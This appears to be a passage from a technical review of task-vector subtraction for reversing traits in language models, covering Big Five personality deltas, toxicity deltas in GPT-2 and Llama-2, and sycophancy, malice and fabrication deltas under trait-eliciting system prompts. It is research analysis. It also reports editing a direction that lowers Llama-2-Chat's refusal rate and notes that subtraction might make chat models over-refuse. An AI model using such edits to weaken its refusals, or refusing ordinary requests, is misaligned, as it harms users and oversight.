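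### Ten fine-tunes and an interview

Each of the ten fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ran for three passes through its data in batches of 64, or about 470 weight updates. Each took about 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors. Sun and colleagues then subtracted each delta at full strength.

They scored the models by using the Big Five Inventory as an interview. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) developed this format in *INCHARACTER* for chatbots that play fictional characters. These chatbots' self-ratings can conflict with their behavior. An item such as "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" becomes an open question, the chatbot answers it in a separate conversation, and a second language model judges the answers. When GPT-4 rated the answers in small batches, its accuracy against human labels was 89%, counting near misses as half right.

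In their version, Sun and colleagues instruct the model to imagine that it is a real person rather than a language model. GPT-4o scores the replies from 1 ("not at all") to 5 (strongly), with 3 as neutral. To check these scores, they had ten people score 400 replies by the same procedure. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the people's at 0.92, while the people's scores correlated with one another's at 0.85.

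Every experiment was repeated five times with some randomness in the model's word choice, but the relevant tables have no error bars. Li and colleagues report the spread for their own fine-tuned 8B models on the same inventory. It was usually 0.2 points or less, but reached 0.5 for low extraversion. A difference of 0.1 points between two models therefore means little.

### Subtracting the high-trait deltas

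The table compares the subtracted models with the models that Sun and colleagues trained directly toward the low pole. Sun and colleagues don't calculate reversal ratios, so the ratios in the last column were calculated from their scores using the definition given earlier.

| Trait | Starting model | High-trait delta subtracted | Trained toward low pole | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 0.90 |
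| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 2.02 | 0.55 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 1.71 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 3.43 |

Subtraction came closest to matching direct training on openness. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, it moved the score a little over half as far as direct training did, and both scores ended up just below neutral. The agreeableness score after subtraction was 2.60, which on GPT-4o's scale describes someone neither warm nor hostile, so subtraction weakened the trait but did not reverse it. Direct training lowered agreeableness to 1.33, and the opposite trait was clear in the model's writing. Asked to introduce itself, it wrote, "I'm only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal."

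Sun and colleagues quote no comparable reply from a subtracted model. When they added deltas, they also counted polite words, expressions of sadness and other vocabulary in self-introductions, but for subtraction they report only interview scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the model at 2.60 was mildly disagreeable throughout, or friendly in some answers and cold in others.

The ratio for neuroticism is nearly meaningless because its denominator is a drop of only 0.37 points. The ratio would be 2.2 if the directly trained model had scored 2.0 instead of 2.2, and 7.5 if it had scored 2.4.

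Direct training toward low neuroticism had a weak effect, even though the score could have fallen further, as the subtracted model reached 1.30. Li and colleagues had a similar result with the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which initially rated itself 3.0 on the same inventory. Ordinary fine-tuning on calm replies lowered the score only to 2.5. They also trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply over another, in this case the calm reply over the high-neuroticism reply to the same line. That model scored 1.1.

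If direct training had also taken Sun and colleagues' model to 1.1, the neuroticism ratio would have been about 0.86. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues used a different model and named the desired trait level in the prompt during testing. Their results also varied between questionnaires. On one with 120 items, the ordinary fine-tune scored 2.0 for neuroticism and the DPO model scored 3.7, higher than before training.

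Sun and colleagues say they chose ordinary fine-tuning because Li and colleagues had found it better than DPO for instilling personality. But Li and colleagues saw "no substantial difference" between the two in trait scores, although ordinary fine-tuning did better on reasoning tests. A ratio above 1 in this study may therefore be due as much to weak training of the opposite trait as to effective subtraction.

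### Subtracting the low-trait deltas

The reverse test should raise every score. Here, direct training means training toward the high pole, and the ratios are again calculated from the published scores.

| Trait | Starting model | Low-trait delta subtracted | Trained toward high pole | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 3.44 | 5.00 | −1.05 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 3.22 | 4.89 | −0.35 |
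| Extraversion | 2.80 | 2.75 | 4.48 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 3.60 | 4.69 | −1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.75 | 4.38 | −0.45 |

Every ratio is negative. Extraversion changed by only 0.05, which could easily be noise, but the other four traits fell by 0.43 to 0.82 points. For example, subtracting the training for disagreeableness made the model less agreeable.

Sun and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They write that subtracting a low-trait vector "increased" the corresponding score, and take this as confirmation that the deltas encode a direction along the trait. That sentence contradicts their table, and both appear unchanged in the September 2025 preprint and in the version published in the EMNLP conference proceedings that November.

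The sentence would be true if it compared the two subtracted models for each trait with each other. Subtracting the low-trait delta always left a higher score than subtracting the high-trait delta, for instance 3.60 against 2.60 for agreeableness. But the question was whether subtraction moves the starting model toward the opposite pole. Mislabelled rows wouldn't explain the contradiction, because all ten scores are below the starting model's. A misprint could explain it only if it affected the whole row of low-trait results.

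A lack of room at the top of the scale can't explain every case. Openness and agreeableness started at 4.24 out of 5, but neuroticism started at 2.57, and direct training raised it to 4.38. Neuroticism is also the oddest case, because training the model to be calm lowered its score to 2.20, and subtracting that training's weight change instead lowered it even more, to 1.75.

The step size may partly explain this result, because Sun and colleagues subtracted deltas only at full strength. When they added deltas, they tried 20 coefficients from 0.1 to 2.0, and the score's correlation with the coefficient was above 0.9. Adding a little of the low-agreeableness delta presumably lowers agreeableness a little. If the score changes smoothly with the weights, subtracting a little should then raise it, and it must start falling before the coefficient reaches −1. A parabola through the three known agreeableness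 scores (1.33 at a coefficient of 1, 4.24 at 0 and 3.60 at −1) peaks near −0.3, less than 0.2 points above the starting score. Three points are too few to fit a curve reliably, but they suggest that even a well-chosen step would have raised agreeableness only slightly.

Sun and colleagues report subtraction results for only one model, one data set and one coefficient. They repeated their experiments on scaling one delta and combining several with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but report no subtraction results for it.

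### Separating the trait from the common fall

Both subtractions lower the score, so part of the fall doesn't depend on which pole the delta came from. For openness, subtracting the high-trait delta changed the score by −1.96, and subtracting the low-trait delta changed it by −0.80. The average, −1.38, is the change common to both. Half the difference, 0.58, is the part due to the choice of pole. The same calculation applies to direct training, which raised the openness score by 0.76 in one direction and lowered it by 2.18 in the other. None of these figures are in the paper, but readers can derive them from its two tables.

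| Trait | Common change, subtracting | Common change, direct training | Trait part, subtracting | Trait part, direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −1.38 | −0.71 | 0.58 | 1.47 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.66 | −0.20 | 0.23 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.42 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| Agreeableness | −1.14 | −1.23 | 0.50 | 1.68 |
| Neuroticism | −1.05 | +0.72 | 0.23 | 1.09 |

The common fall is larger than the trait part for every trait, though only slightly for extraversion, so the reversal ratios for the high-trait deltas overstate the reversal. Neuroticism fell by 1.27 points when Sun and colleagues subtracted the high-neuroticism delta, but 1.05 of those points were part of the common fall. A researcher who had tested only high-trait deltas would have counted the full 1.27 points as reversal.

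The trait part gives a fairer comparison. Subtraction reproduced 55% of the trait part of direct training for extraversion, 39% for openness, 30% for agreeableness, 21% for neuroticism and 16% for conscientiousness. These percentages are all positive, so the deltas contain some information about direction, as Sun and colleagues claim, but much less than the fall in the high-trait scores suggests.

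The results in the table do not fit a linear model in which a component shared by all ten deltas causes the common fall. If every delta contained the same lesson in casual conversation, and that lesson raised trait scores, subtracting any delta would lower the scores and adding it would raise them by the same amount. But under direct training, the common change was also a fall for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. For extraversion and neuroticism it was a rise, as predicted, but smaller than the fall under subtraction.

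The linear prediction fails most clearly for individual models. Subtracting the low-agreeableness delta lowered agreeableness by 0.64. If the effect were linear, adding the delta would raise agreeableness from 4.24 to 4.88, but adding it lowered the score to 1.33. The linear prediction for the low pole has the wrong sign for all five traits, and it is off by about 3 points for openness, 2 for conscientiousness and 3.5 for agreeableness.

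So the common fall probably has different causes for different traits. Agreeableness fell by about the same amount whether Sun and colleagues added the pair of deltas or subtracted them. A shared component alone can't produce this result unless the response is strongly curved, but a score that starts near its maximum and drops under almost any disturbance would. Openness started equally high and shows a milder form of the pattern. Conscientiousness started lower, at 3.65, and its linear predictions stay within the scale, so a ceiling is a less convincing explanation for its fall.

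The results for neuroticism and extraversion fit a shared component much better. For both traits, the common change was a rise under direct training and a fall under subtraction. This makes sense because Big5-Chat replies come from people with friends, plans and moods, and a model that learns to imitate them may talk more about worrying or going out, whichever pole it is learning. Subtracting the delta would remove this tendency. This could also explain why training on calm replies lowered neuroticism so little, since even those replies came from someone with feelings.

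### Replies that begin "As an AI"

Sun and colleagues noticed that subtracted models answered some interview questions with disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". They suggest that subtraction had reduced the model's general ability to converse naturally and coherently, as well as the trait. They propose that each delta encodes common conversational structures and emotional expressions along with its own trait, so a negative coefficient removes all of them.

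The disclaimers can affect the scores because GPT-4o's instructions call for a number between 1 and 5, with no option for a reply that declines the question. If someone asks whether the model worries a lot and it replies that it has no feelings, GPT-4o could reasonably choose 1 because the reply shows no neuroticism, or 3 because it gives no evidence either way. Sun and colleagues don't report how GPT-4o scored such replies or how many replies contained a disclaimer.

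Neutral scores for disclaimers can't explain the falls in extraversion and neuroticism. They would have pulled every average toward 3, raising both traits, which started at 2.80 and 2.57. Instead, extraversion fell as low as 1.35 and neuroticism as low as 1.30. Either GPT-4o scored disclaimers as an absence of these traits, or something other than disclaimers caused the falls. Neutral scores could help to explain the falls in openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, which started above 3.

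Disclaimers would account for the whole common fall if they made up about 25% of the replies for conscientiousness, 35% for agreeableness, 42% for extraversion, 43% for openness and 67% for neuroticism. This assumes that GPT-4o gave every disclaimer a 1 and that all other replies scored the same as the starting model's. The neuroticism figure is high for something the paper mentions in a single sentence, although questions about worry and low mood are the most likely to prompt a remark about having no feelings. The assumption that every disclaimer scored 1 is doubtful for agreeableness, because a chatbot that answers a question about helpfulness by explaining that, as an AI, it exists to help people would probably get a high score.

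The comparison with human raters doesn't show how the disclaimers should be scored. The raters followed the same procedure as GPT-4o, so they would have faced the same choice between 1 and 3. If they and GPT-4o both chose 1, the correlation would be high, but a calm person and a machine that denies having moods would still get the same score. Sun and colleagues also don't say whether the 400 replies included any from subtracted models.

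A disclaimer may not be a sign of damage, either. "As an AI, I do not have feelings" is a grammatical, relevant and ordinary thing for a chat model to write, although it fails to follow the instruction to imagine being a real person. All ten fine-tunes trained the model to answer as a person, so subtracting that training might make it answer as an AI assistant again. On this reading, the subtracted model is as capable as before but refuses to play a human character, so an interview about its personality measures little besides that refusal.

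Sun and colleagues' other measurements are not enough to choose between the two readings. They tested instruction following with AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark, and found no notable change when they added a single delta at any strength up to 2.0, but they report no such test at −1. They also found no significant difference between the internal activations of the starting and fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems. Subtracting a delta may therefore also have little effect on how the model processes mathematics, which is mild evidence that any damage is confined to conversation. But this infers the effect of subtraction from the effect of addition, and the interview scores show that such inferences can be badly wrong.

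The paper's evidence for a shared component is that the ten deltas are similar, with reported cosine similarities above 0.3. If that includes opposite poles of the same trait, as the wording suggests, the deltas for high and low agreeableness point partly the same way. For two deltas of equal length, a cosine of 0.3 means that the shared component makes up 65% of each one's squared length.

A large overlap shows that the deltas have a lot in common but doesn't identify what they share. It could be the habit of answering as a person, as the disclaimers suggest, the length and layout of the replies, or the subject matter of the 10,000 opening lines. Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the overlap when combining several deltas. They used a method called DaRE, which sets a random half of each delta's entries to zero and doubles the rest. The average correlation between intended and measured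 traits rose from 0.575 to 0.646, which supports their view that overlapping deltas interfere with one another. But DaRE doesn't isolate the shared component, because random deletion affects shared and trait-specific changes alike, and doubling the remaining entries restores both on average.

Two further experiments would test the explanation without new training. The first subtracts the average of all ten deltas, which favours neither pole of any trait. If the shared component causes the disclaimers, the resulting model should produce them too, and its neuroticism and extraversion scores should fall. The second subtracts half of a two-sided delta, in which the shared component cancels out, and counts the remaining disclaimers. If they disappear while the trait score still falls, Sun and colleagues' deltas contained a usable opposite that the conversational training masked.

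## Toxicity deltas and the unrelated content removed with them

Toxicity was an early test of trait subtraction. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a toxicity delta made a model's writing less toxic than training on non-toxic text did. When other researchers tried the same edit on a larger model, the model also lost some of its ability to reason. Like the Big Five deltas, a toxicity delta includes changes unrelated to its trait, and later researchers tried to filter these out before subtracting.

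### The GPT-2 experiment

Ilharco and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that continues text but was not trained as a chatbot. They fine-tuned it with five passes through the most toxic comments in Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from news sites, and subtracted the resulting delta.

Each model then generated 1,000 texts, all beginning "I don't care if this is controversial" to invite toxic continuations, and the classifier Detoxify scored their toxicity. To check for damage, Ilharco and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

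| Model | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity delta subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random weight change | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |

The random weight change was as large as the delta in every layer but had no effect, so the fall in toxicity depended on the delta's direction.

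Gradient ascent fine-tunes the model to make the toxic comments less likely, whereas subtraction fine-tunes it to make them more likely and then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Gradient ascent eliminated all toxic outputs, but the perplexity shows that it also wrecked the model.

This comparison somewhat disadvantaged gradient ascent. Ilharco and colleagues tried subtraction at eleven strengths from 0 to 1 and reported the largest that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the starting model's, but they applied the gradient-ascent weight change in full. In their tests on image models, applying only part of that change gave a better trade-off than subtraction between forgetting the target task and keeping other abilities.

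Subtraction lowered the share of toxic texts by 4 points and training on non-toxic comments lowered it by 3, so the reversal ratio on this measure is 1.33. The model edited by subtraction produced 8 toxic texts and the one trained on non-toxic comments produced 18, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. The fall from 48 toxic texts before subtraction to 8 after it is far too big for chance.

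Subtraction had a weaker effect in smaller versions of GPT-2. It lowered the toxic share from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. The random weight change also lowered the share in GPT-2 Small, to 3.2%.

### Less toxicity without more courtesy

A ratio above 1 means that subtraction reduced GPT-2's toxicity more than direct training did. It doesn't show that GPT-2 gained a strong version of the opposite trait, because a toxicity scale like Detoxify's doesn't distinguish courteous text from neutral text, and direct training didn't aim for courtesy. Nobody measured whether either model became more polite.

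Training on non-toxic comments also worked less well than subtraction. GPT-2 Large already wrote non-toxic texts 95% of the time, so it could learn little about toxicity from those comments and much more from toxic ones. Fine-tuning on toxic comments multiplied the odds of a toxic text by about 26. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model divided the odds by about 6, while training on non-toxic comments divided them by less than 3.

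Ilharco and colleagues found a similar pattern across their image tasks. The more fine-tuning improved accuracy on a task, the more subtracting the resulting delta lowered that accuracy. They warn that subtraction works less well when a model already strongly shows the unwanted behaviour, because fine-tuning then adds little and the delta points less clearly toward the behaviour.

Some of the fall in toxicity may come from the style of reader comments, a shared component that subtraction removes and direct training adds. Reader comments are probably more hostile than the rest of what GPT-2 writes, and if so, the change of style would favour subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues had trained both models needed to check this with a two-sided delta.

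### Plain subtraction on Llama-2-7B

*Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) subtracted a toxicity delta from Llama-2-7B as one of several comparisons for its own method. It measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. RealToxicityPrompts gives the model openings to continue, and the paper used the "challenge" subset, which is especially likely to produce toxic text. Each ToxiGen prompt lists several hateful statements about a group of people, and the model writes the next one.

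Subtraction lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 51.4% to 17.3%, but on ToxiGen only from 79.1% to 73.1%. The average score on four control tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. About half of this loss came from a set of hard reasoning puzzles, where the score fell from 39.0 to 30.1. Scores on general knowledge and on reading questions in several languages fell by 4 to 5 points, while the score for school mathematics stayed the same. (It was only 14.6 to begin with.)

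Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse than subtraction, raising toxicity on ToxiGen to 86.7%. Subtraction's reversal ratio is therefore −0.79, even though subtraction lowered toxicity. Wang and colleagues blame their training data, the Jigsaw dataset of online comments, in which some hostile comments are labeled non-toxic. The fine-tuned model's control average also fell to 22.9, so the damage was not limited to toxicity.

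They also trained a model with DPO, which lowered toxicity to 68.7% on ToxiGen and 8.5% on RealToxicityPrompts, with almost no loss on the control tests. Measured against DPO, subtraction has a reversal ratio of 0.58 on ToxiGen and 0.79 on RealToxicityPrompts. As with neuroticism in the Big Five experiments, subtraction looked better than direct training partly because the direct training was poor.

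### Separating the toxic part of the delta

An obvious explanation for the lost reasoning ability is that the delta contains more than toxicity. In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue that a toxicity delta mixes toxic content with general knowledge, so plain subtraction removes both. To address this, they first fine-tune the model on non-toxic text so that it learns the format, and split the resulting weights into orthogonal components. They then measure how much toxic training changes each component.

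Gao and colleagues treat large changes as toxic content and small ones as general knowledge, and subtract only the large ones. They reason that training on material a model has already learned barely changes its weights. An unfamiliar format could also cause large changes, but the preliminary fine-tune should reduce that problem. They report that their method removes unwanted content better than plain subtraction and harms the model less.

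In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) looked for the unrelated content by comparing the toxicity delta with deltas from models that other people had trained for other purposes. They first made two toxicity deltas by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B separately on toxic examples from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Both fine-tunes used rank-256 DoRA adapters, a variant of LoRA.

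They then downloaded other fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B and calculated a delta for each. The paper's main text mentions seven of these models, but the appendix lists ten. The models' training data included physics problems, clinical notes, questions about the Roman Empire, text in 500 languages and ordinary chat.

The comparison handles one weight matrix at a time. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, and a delta for that matrix can change the output only along certain directions, which together make up its column space. If $W_i$ is the part of delta $i$ that belongs to this matrix, a singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions $U_i$ that span the column space:

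$$W_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top, \qquad P_i = U_iU_i^\top$$

The projection $P_i$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in delta $i$'s column space and deletes the rest. Applying two deltas' projections one after the other, $P_1P_2$, leaves a direction unchanged only if it lies in both column spaces. The eigenvalues of this product measure the overlap, from 0 for a direction with no overlap to 1 for a direction the two deltas share completely.

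Separate fine-tunes never line up perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85. This allows an angle of up to about 23 degrees between the two column spaces. They collect the shared directions in a matrix $Z$ and split the toxicity delta in two:

$$W_{shared} = ZZ^\top W_{tox}, \qquad W_{unique} = W_{tox} - W_{shared}$$

They repeat this with the other deltas, removing the overlap each time, then subtract a multiple of what remains from the starting model's weights.

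Suppose a toxicity delta changes a layer's output along two directions, one for short answers and one for insults, while a physics delta changes it along the same short-answer direction and another for equations. Because both deltas share the short-answer direction, the toxicity delta's unique component contains only the insult direction. Subtracting that component should make the model less insulting without affecting the length of its answers.

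The projections ignore sign because a delta and its exact negative have the same column space. If a comparison model's delta were the exact negative of the toxicity delta, the method would classify the whole toxicity delta as shared and leave nothing to subtract. Damirchi and colleagues included Llama-2-Chat among the comparison models, and its training discouraged harmful replies, so the method may have discarded some useful information about toxicity. Similarly, comparing a high-agreeableness delta with a low-agreeableness one would tend to remove agreeableness itself.

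The method also needs deltas that use only some of the available directions. Full fine-tuning usually changes a matrix along nearly all of them, at least slightly. Comparing the toxicity delta with a delta from full fine-tuning would therefore make all of the toxicity delta look shared, unless one first discarded the weaker directions.

### Toxicity and control scores after the split

The table gives toxicity as a percentage and the control average out of 100. All results except those in the last row come from Wang and colleagues.

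| Method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 8.5 | 35.6 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 |
| Safe activation | 71.9 | 38.9 | 34.2 |
| Feature subtraction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 21.6 |
| Model surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
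| Unique component subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

Contrastive decoding, safe activation and feature subtraction intervene while the model generates text. Wang and colleagues' own method, model surgery, is to train a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the model's activations, then add the classifier's direction to selected rows of the weights.

Damirchi and colleagues achieved the lowest toxicity on ToxiGen and nearly the lowest on RealToxicityPrompts, while the control average fell by less than 2 points. They call the ToxiGen result a 47% reduction, but the score fell by 47 percentage points, which is 59% of its starting value. The table's last row has two control averages because there were two toxicity deltas, so the two toxicity scores probably belong to different edited models. If so, the table doesn't show whether subtracting the ToxiGen component also helps on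 RealToxicityPrompts.

Damirchi and colleagues attribute the failure of plain subtraction to the shared component, but this comparison can't isolate that cause. The plain-subtraction figures come from a different delta, which Wang and colleagues apparently made from Jigsaw comments. Damirchi and colleagues trained their deltas on the same two datasets they used for testing, though on separate examples. A delta trained on ToxiGen should do better on ToxiGen than one trained on Jigsaw comments, whether or not it is split first. The proper control is to subtract the same ToxiGen delta without splitting it.

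Varying the set of comparison models gives better evidence. When Damirchi and colleagues used only two, both chat models, the control scores fell most as they subtracted more of the toxicity component. With more comparison models, the scores fell more slowly, and the full set gave the best balance between low toxicity and retained ability. This fits their explanation, but each added model also shrinks the remaining component, so the same coefficient changes the weights less. Removing an equal number of random directions would show how much of the benefit comes from this smaller change.

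The results also depend on the cut-off for counting a direction as shared. With a cut-off above 0.85, the method removed fewer directions, and the control scores fell sharply when Damirchi and colleagues subtracted a large multiple of the delta. With a cut-off of 0.8, the control scores stayed steady, but toxicity remained higher, even at coefficients of −4.5 to −5. Some of the directions that the toxicity delta shares with unrelated models therefore seem to affect toxicity too.

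Even after the best edit, the model still produced toxic text on nearly a third of ToxiGen prompts. A toxicity score also doesn't measure whether the text that replaces toxic output makes sense. Wang and colleagues print some examples from their edited model. After a list of slurs against Native Americans, it wrote "native americans are the original people of the land", which is a sensible reply. After a similar list about Chinese people, it wrote that "we will be in china in 10 minutes", which is harmless but nonsensical.

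### Why the GPT-2 and Llama results differ

The measured drop in toxicity depends on the test. When Wang and colleagues subtracted one delta from one model, toxicity fell by 66% of its starting value on RealToxicityPrompts but by 8% on ToxiGen. Ilharco and colleagues used a comparatively mild opening phrase, which GPT-2 Large continued with toxic text less than 5% of the time before any editing. Continuing a list of slurs without adding another is much harder. On the more challenging RealToxicityPrompts, Ilharco and colleagues also saw toxicity fall but concluded that there was "still significant headroom for improvement".

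The way researchers count toxic texts also changes the result. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) measures the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If GPT-2's texts were independent of one another and equally likely to be toxic, that chance would fall about fourfold, from 71% before subtraction to 18% after it, while the share of individual texts that are toxic would fall sixfold.

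The size of the step probably explains part of the damage to Llama. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.10 to 7.69 after subtraction, an increase of 26%, compared with 3% for GPT-2 Large. Ilharco and colleagues allowed a rise of only 0.5. Under that limit, Wang and colleagues would have had to take a smaller step, which would presumably have done less harm and removed less toxicity. They also found that longer training made the deltas work better on their target behaviours, but general ability fell badly when the deltas worked nearly as well as model surgery.

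The GPT-2 edit may have done similar damage that nobody noticed. Ilharco and colleagues checked only perplexity for their language models, and GPT-2 is too weak at reasoning puzzles for a loss to show up clearly. Their result shows only that the edited model still predicted Wikipedia text well.

Llama's high starting toxicity is another plausible cause. If Ilharco and colleagues' warning about behaviours that a model already shows strongly applies here, subtraction should work poorly on ToxiGen, where the unedited model was toxic 79.1% of the time, and better on RealToxicityPrompts. The results fit this pattern, but the two tests differ in other ways. Model size is a less convincing explanation, since subtraction worked better in larger versions of GPT-2. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

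### Evidence from newer models and chat models

GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B are both base models, with no training as chat assistants. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test that subtracts a toxicity delta from a recent chat model. Some current work on direct training also uses old models. For example, *Detoxification for LLM* fine-tunes GPT2-XL, Llama-2-7B and two others of similar age on cleaned-up text.

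Results from base models may not carry over to chat models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that instruction training leaves a model's stored facts largely in place but substantially changes the internal directions that control refusals. Fine-tuning would probably have to weaken a chat model's refusals to make it toxic. Subtracting the resulting delta might then make the model refuse too often, and every refusal would count as a success on a toxicity score.

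Newer detoxification methods often remove a toxic component instead of reversing it. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) does this for six models, including Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, by projecting out a set of toxic directions. Projection reduces the model's component along those directions to zero, whereas subtraction can push it past zero. Projection therefore suits a developer who wants to remove toxicity without adding its opposite.

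Wang and colleagues reversed an edit in a chat model, though for refusals instead of toxicity. They trained a classifier on examples of the model refusing harmful requests and complying with them. Adding the resulting direction to Llama-2-Chat's weights raised its refusal rate from 64.6% to 77.4%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 49.5%. General ability barely changed either way. These nearly symmetrical changes came from a direction built with examples of both behaviours, while a one-sided toxicity delta uses examples of only one.

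The nearest recent test on toxicity itself changes activations rather than weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a system prompt to instruct Llama-3.3-70B to insult people, then tests whether steering can restore civil replies. A judge scores non-toxicity and coherence separately. One method restored civility only at strengths that had already ruined the model's general ability to follow instructions. Methods that accounted for how far the activations already pointed in the relevant direction restored civility about as well, with no measurable loss of that ability.

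## Sycophancy, malice and fabrication: subtraction when the prompt asks for the trait

Perin and colleagues tested subtraction on two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, while a system prompt told the models to misbehave. They tested evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), three traits from Persona Vectors, a public set of prompts and scoring instructions. Subtracting a delta always weakened the trait, often drastically. With one-sided deltas, however, no score fell below the unedited model's score without the prompt, so subtraction seems mostly to have cancelled the prompt's effect.

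### Why the test needs a prompt

Ordinary chat models hardly show these traits. Without special instructions, Llama scored 0.00 for evil and 3.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100, so an edit could lower its sycophancy score by at most 3.60 points. Perin and colleagues therefore combined 20 questions with five system prompts that elicit the trait, sampled ten replies to each of the 100 combinations, and used GPT-4.1-mini to score them. Under these prompts, Llama's sycophancy score rose to 92.06.

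Perin and colleagues made the deltas using the same kind of prompt. They had the starting model answer questions under trait-inducing prompts and kept the replies that scored at least 50 for both the trait and coherence. The one-sided delta used only those replies, while the two-sided delta also used replies written under trait-suppressing prompts.

Adding the one-sided delta had much the same effect as the prompt, raising Llama's unprompted sycophancy to 89.55. So in the subtraction test, the prompt pushes the model toward the trait and the subtracted delta pushes it away. If the two pushes were equally strong, the model would behave as it does without the prompt or the subtraction.

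Perin and colleagues chose each coefficient by testing addition. They took the one that gave the highest trait score while keeping coherence at 70 or above, then used its negative for subtraction without further tuning. They list no coefficient for the one-sided deltas, which suggests that they applied those at full strength.

### How far the scores fell

The table gives the average trait scores. The last column is for Perin and colleagues' own method, which needs no fine-tuning.

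| Model and trait | Unedited, no prompt | Unedited, prompted | One-sided delta subtracted, prompted | Two-sided delta subtracted, prompted | Training-free edit subtracted, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 95.42 | 8.59 | 1.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.03 | 97.53 | 26.02 | 3.26 | 1.85 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.60 | 92.06 | 32.29 | 24.91 | 14.62 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 69.85 | 24.46 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
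| Qwen, hallucination | 11.46 | 79.94 | 33.66 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.35 | 64.72 | 10.48 | 5.79 | 3.14 |

Subtracting a one-sided delta removed between 65% and 91% of the rise in score that the prompt had caused. All six scores stayed above those of the unedited model without a prompt. One would expect this if the delta contained roughly what the prompt adds.

The subtraction may still have reversed the trait, because a model that tends to avoid flattery might still partly follow a strong instruction to flatter. Scoring the subtracted models without the prompt would help settle this, but Perin and colleagues report no such scores. It wouldn't help for evil, because the unedited models already score 0.00.

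They also built an edit for optimism, but they added it and never subtracted it. Subtracting it would have been a better test, because both models score high for optimism without any prompt (81.08 for Llama and 83.01 for Qwen), which leaves plenty of room for the scores to fall, and because optimism has a recognisable opposite in pessimism.

Scores varied widely between prompts. Qwen's evil score averaged 24.46, with a standard deviation of 34.21 across prompts. If a third of the prompts scored 75 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 25 and the standard deviation about 35, so the result looks more like strong malice on some prompts than mild malice on all of them. Perin and colleagues similarly describe some prompts as reliably producing the trait and others as producing little or none. Llama's sycophancy score averaged 32.29, with a standard deviation of 26.74, so it probably also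 mixes very sycophantic replies with ordinary ones.

The subtracted models mostly wrote sensible replies, so incoherence does not explain their lower trait scores. The largest fall in coherence for any one-sided delta was from 90.72 to 80.47, for Llama under the evil prompts. Under the sycophancy prompts, Llama's coherence rose from 89.48 to 96.56. Subtracting all three one-sided deltas from Llama at once did more damage. Its evil and sycophancy scores fell to 0.25 and 6.16, but its hallucination score rose to 44.71, compared with 26.02 after subtracting the hallucination delta alone. Coherence dropped below 60 under the evil and sycophancy prompts.

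None of these results gives a reversal ratio, because Perin and colleagues don't test a model trained directly toward the opposite trait. Each two-sided delta is computed partly from a model fine-tuned on trait-suppressing replies, so scoring that model under the eliciting prompts would have supplied the comparison.

### One-sided and two-sided deltas

Two-sided deltas suppressed the trait more than one-sided deltas in all six cases. For hallucination, the models edited with two-sided deltas scored well below the unedited models without a prompt (3.26 versus 17.03 on Llama, and 0.00 versus 11.46 on Qwen), even though the edited models were told to make things up. This looks more like a reversal than any of the one-sided results.

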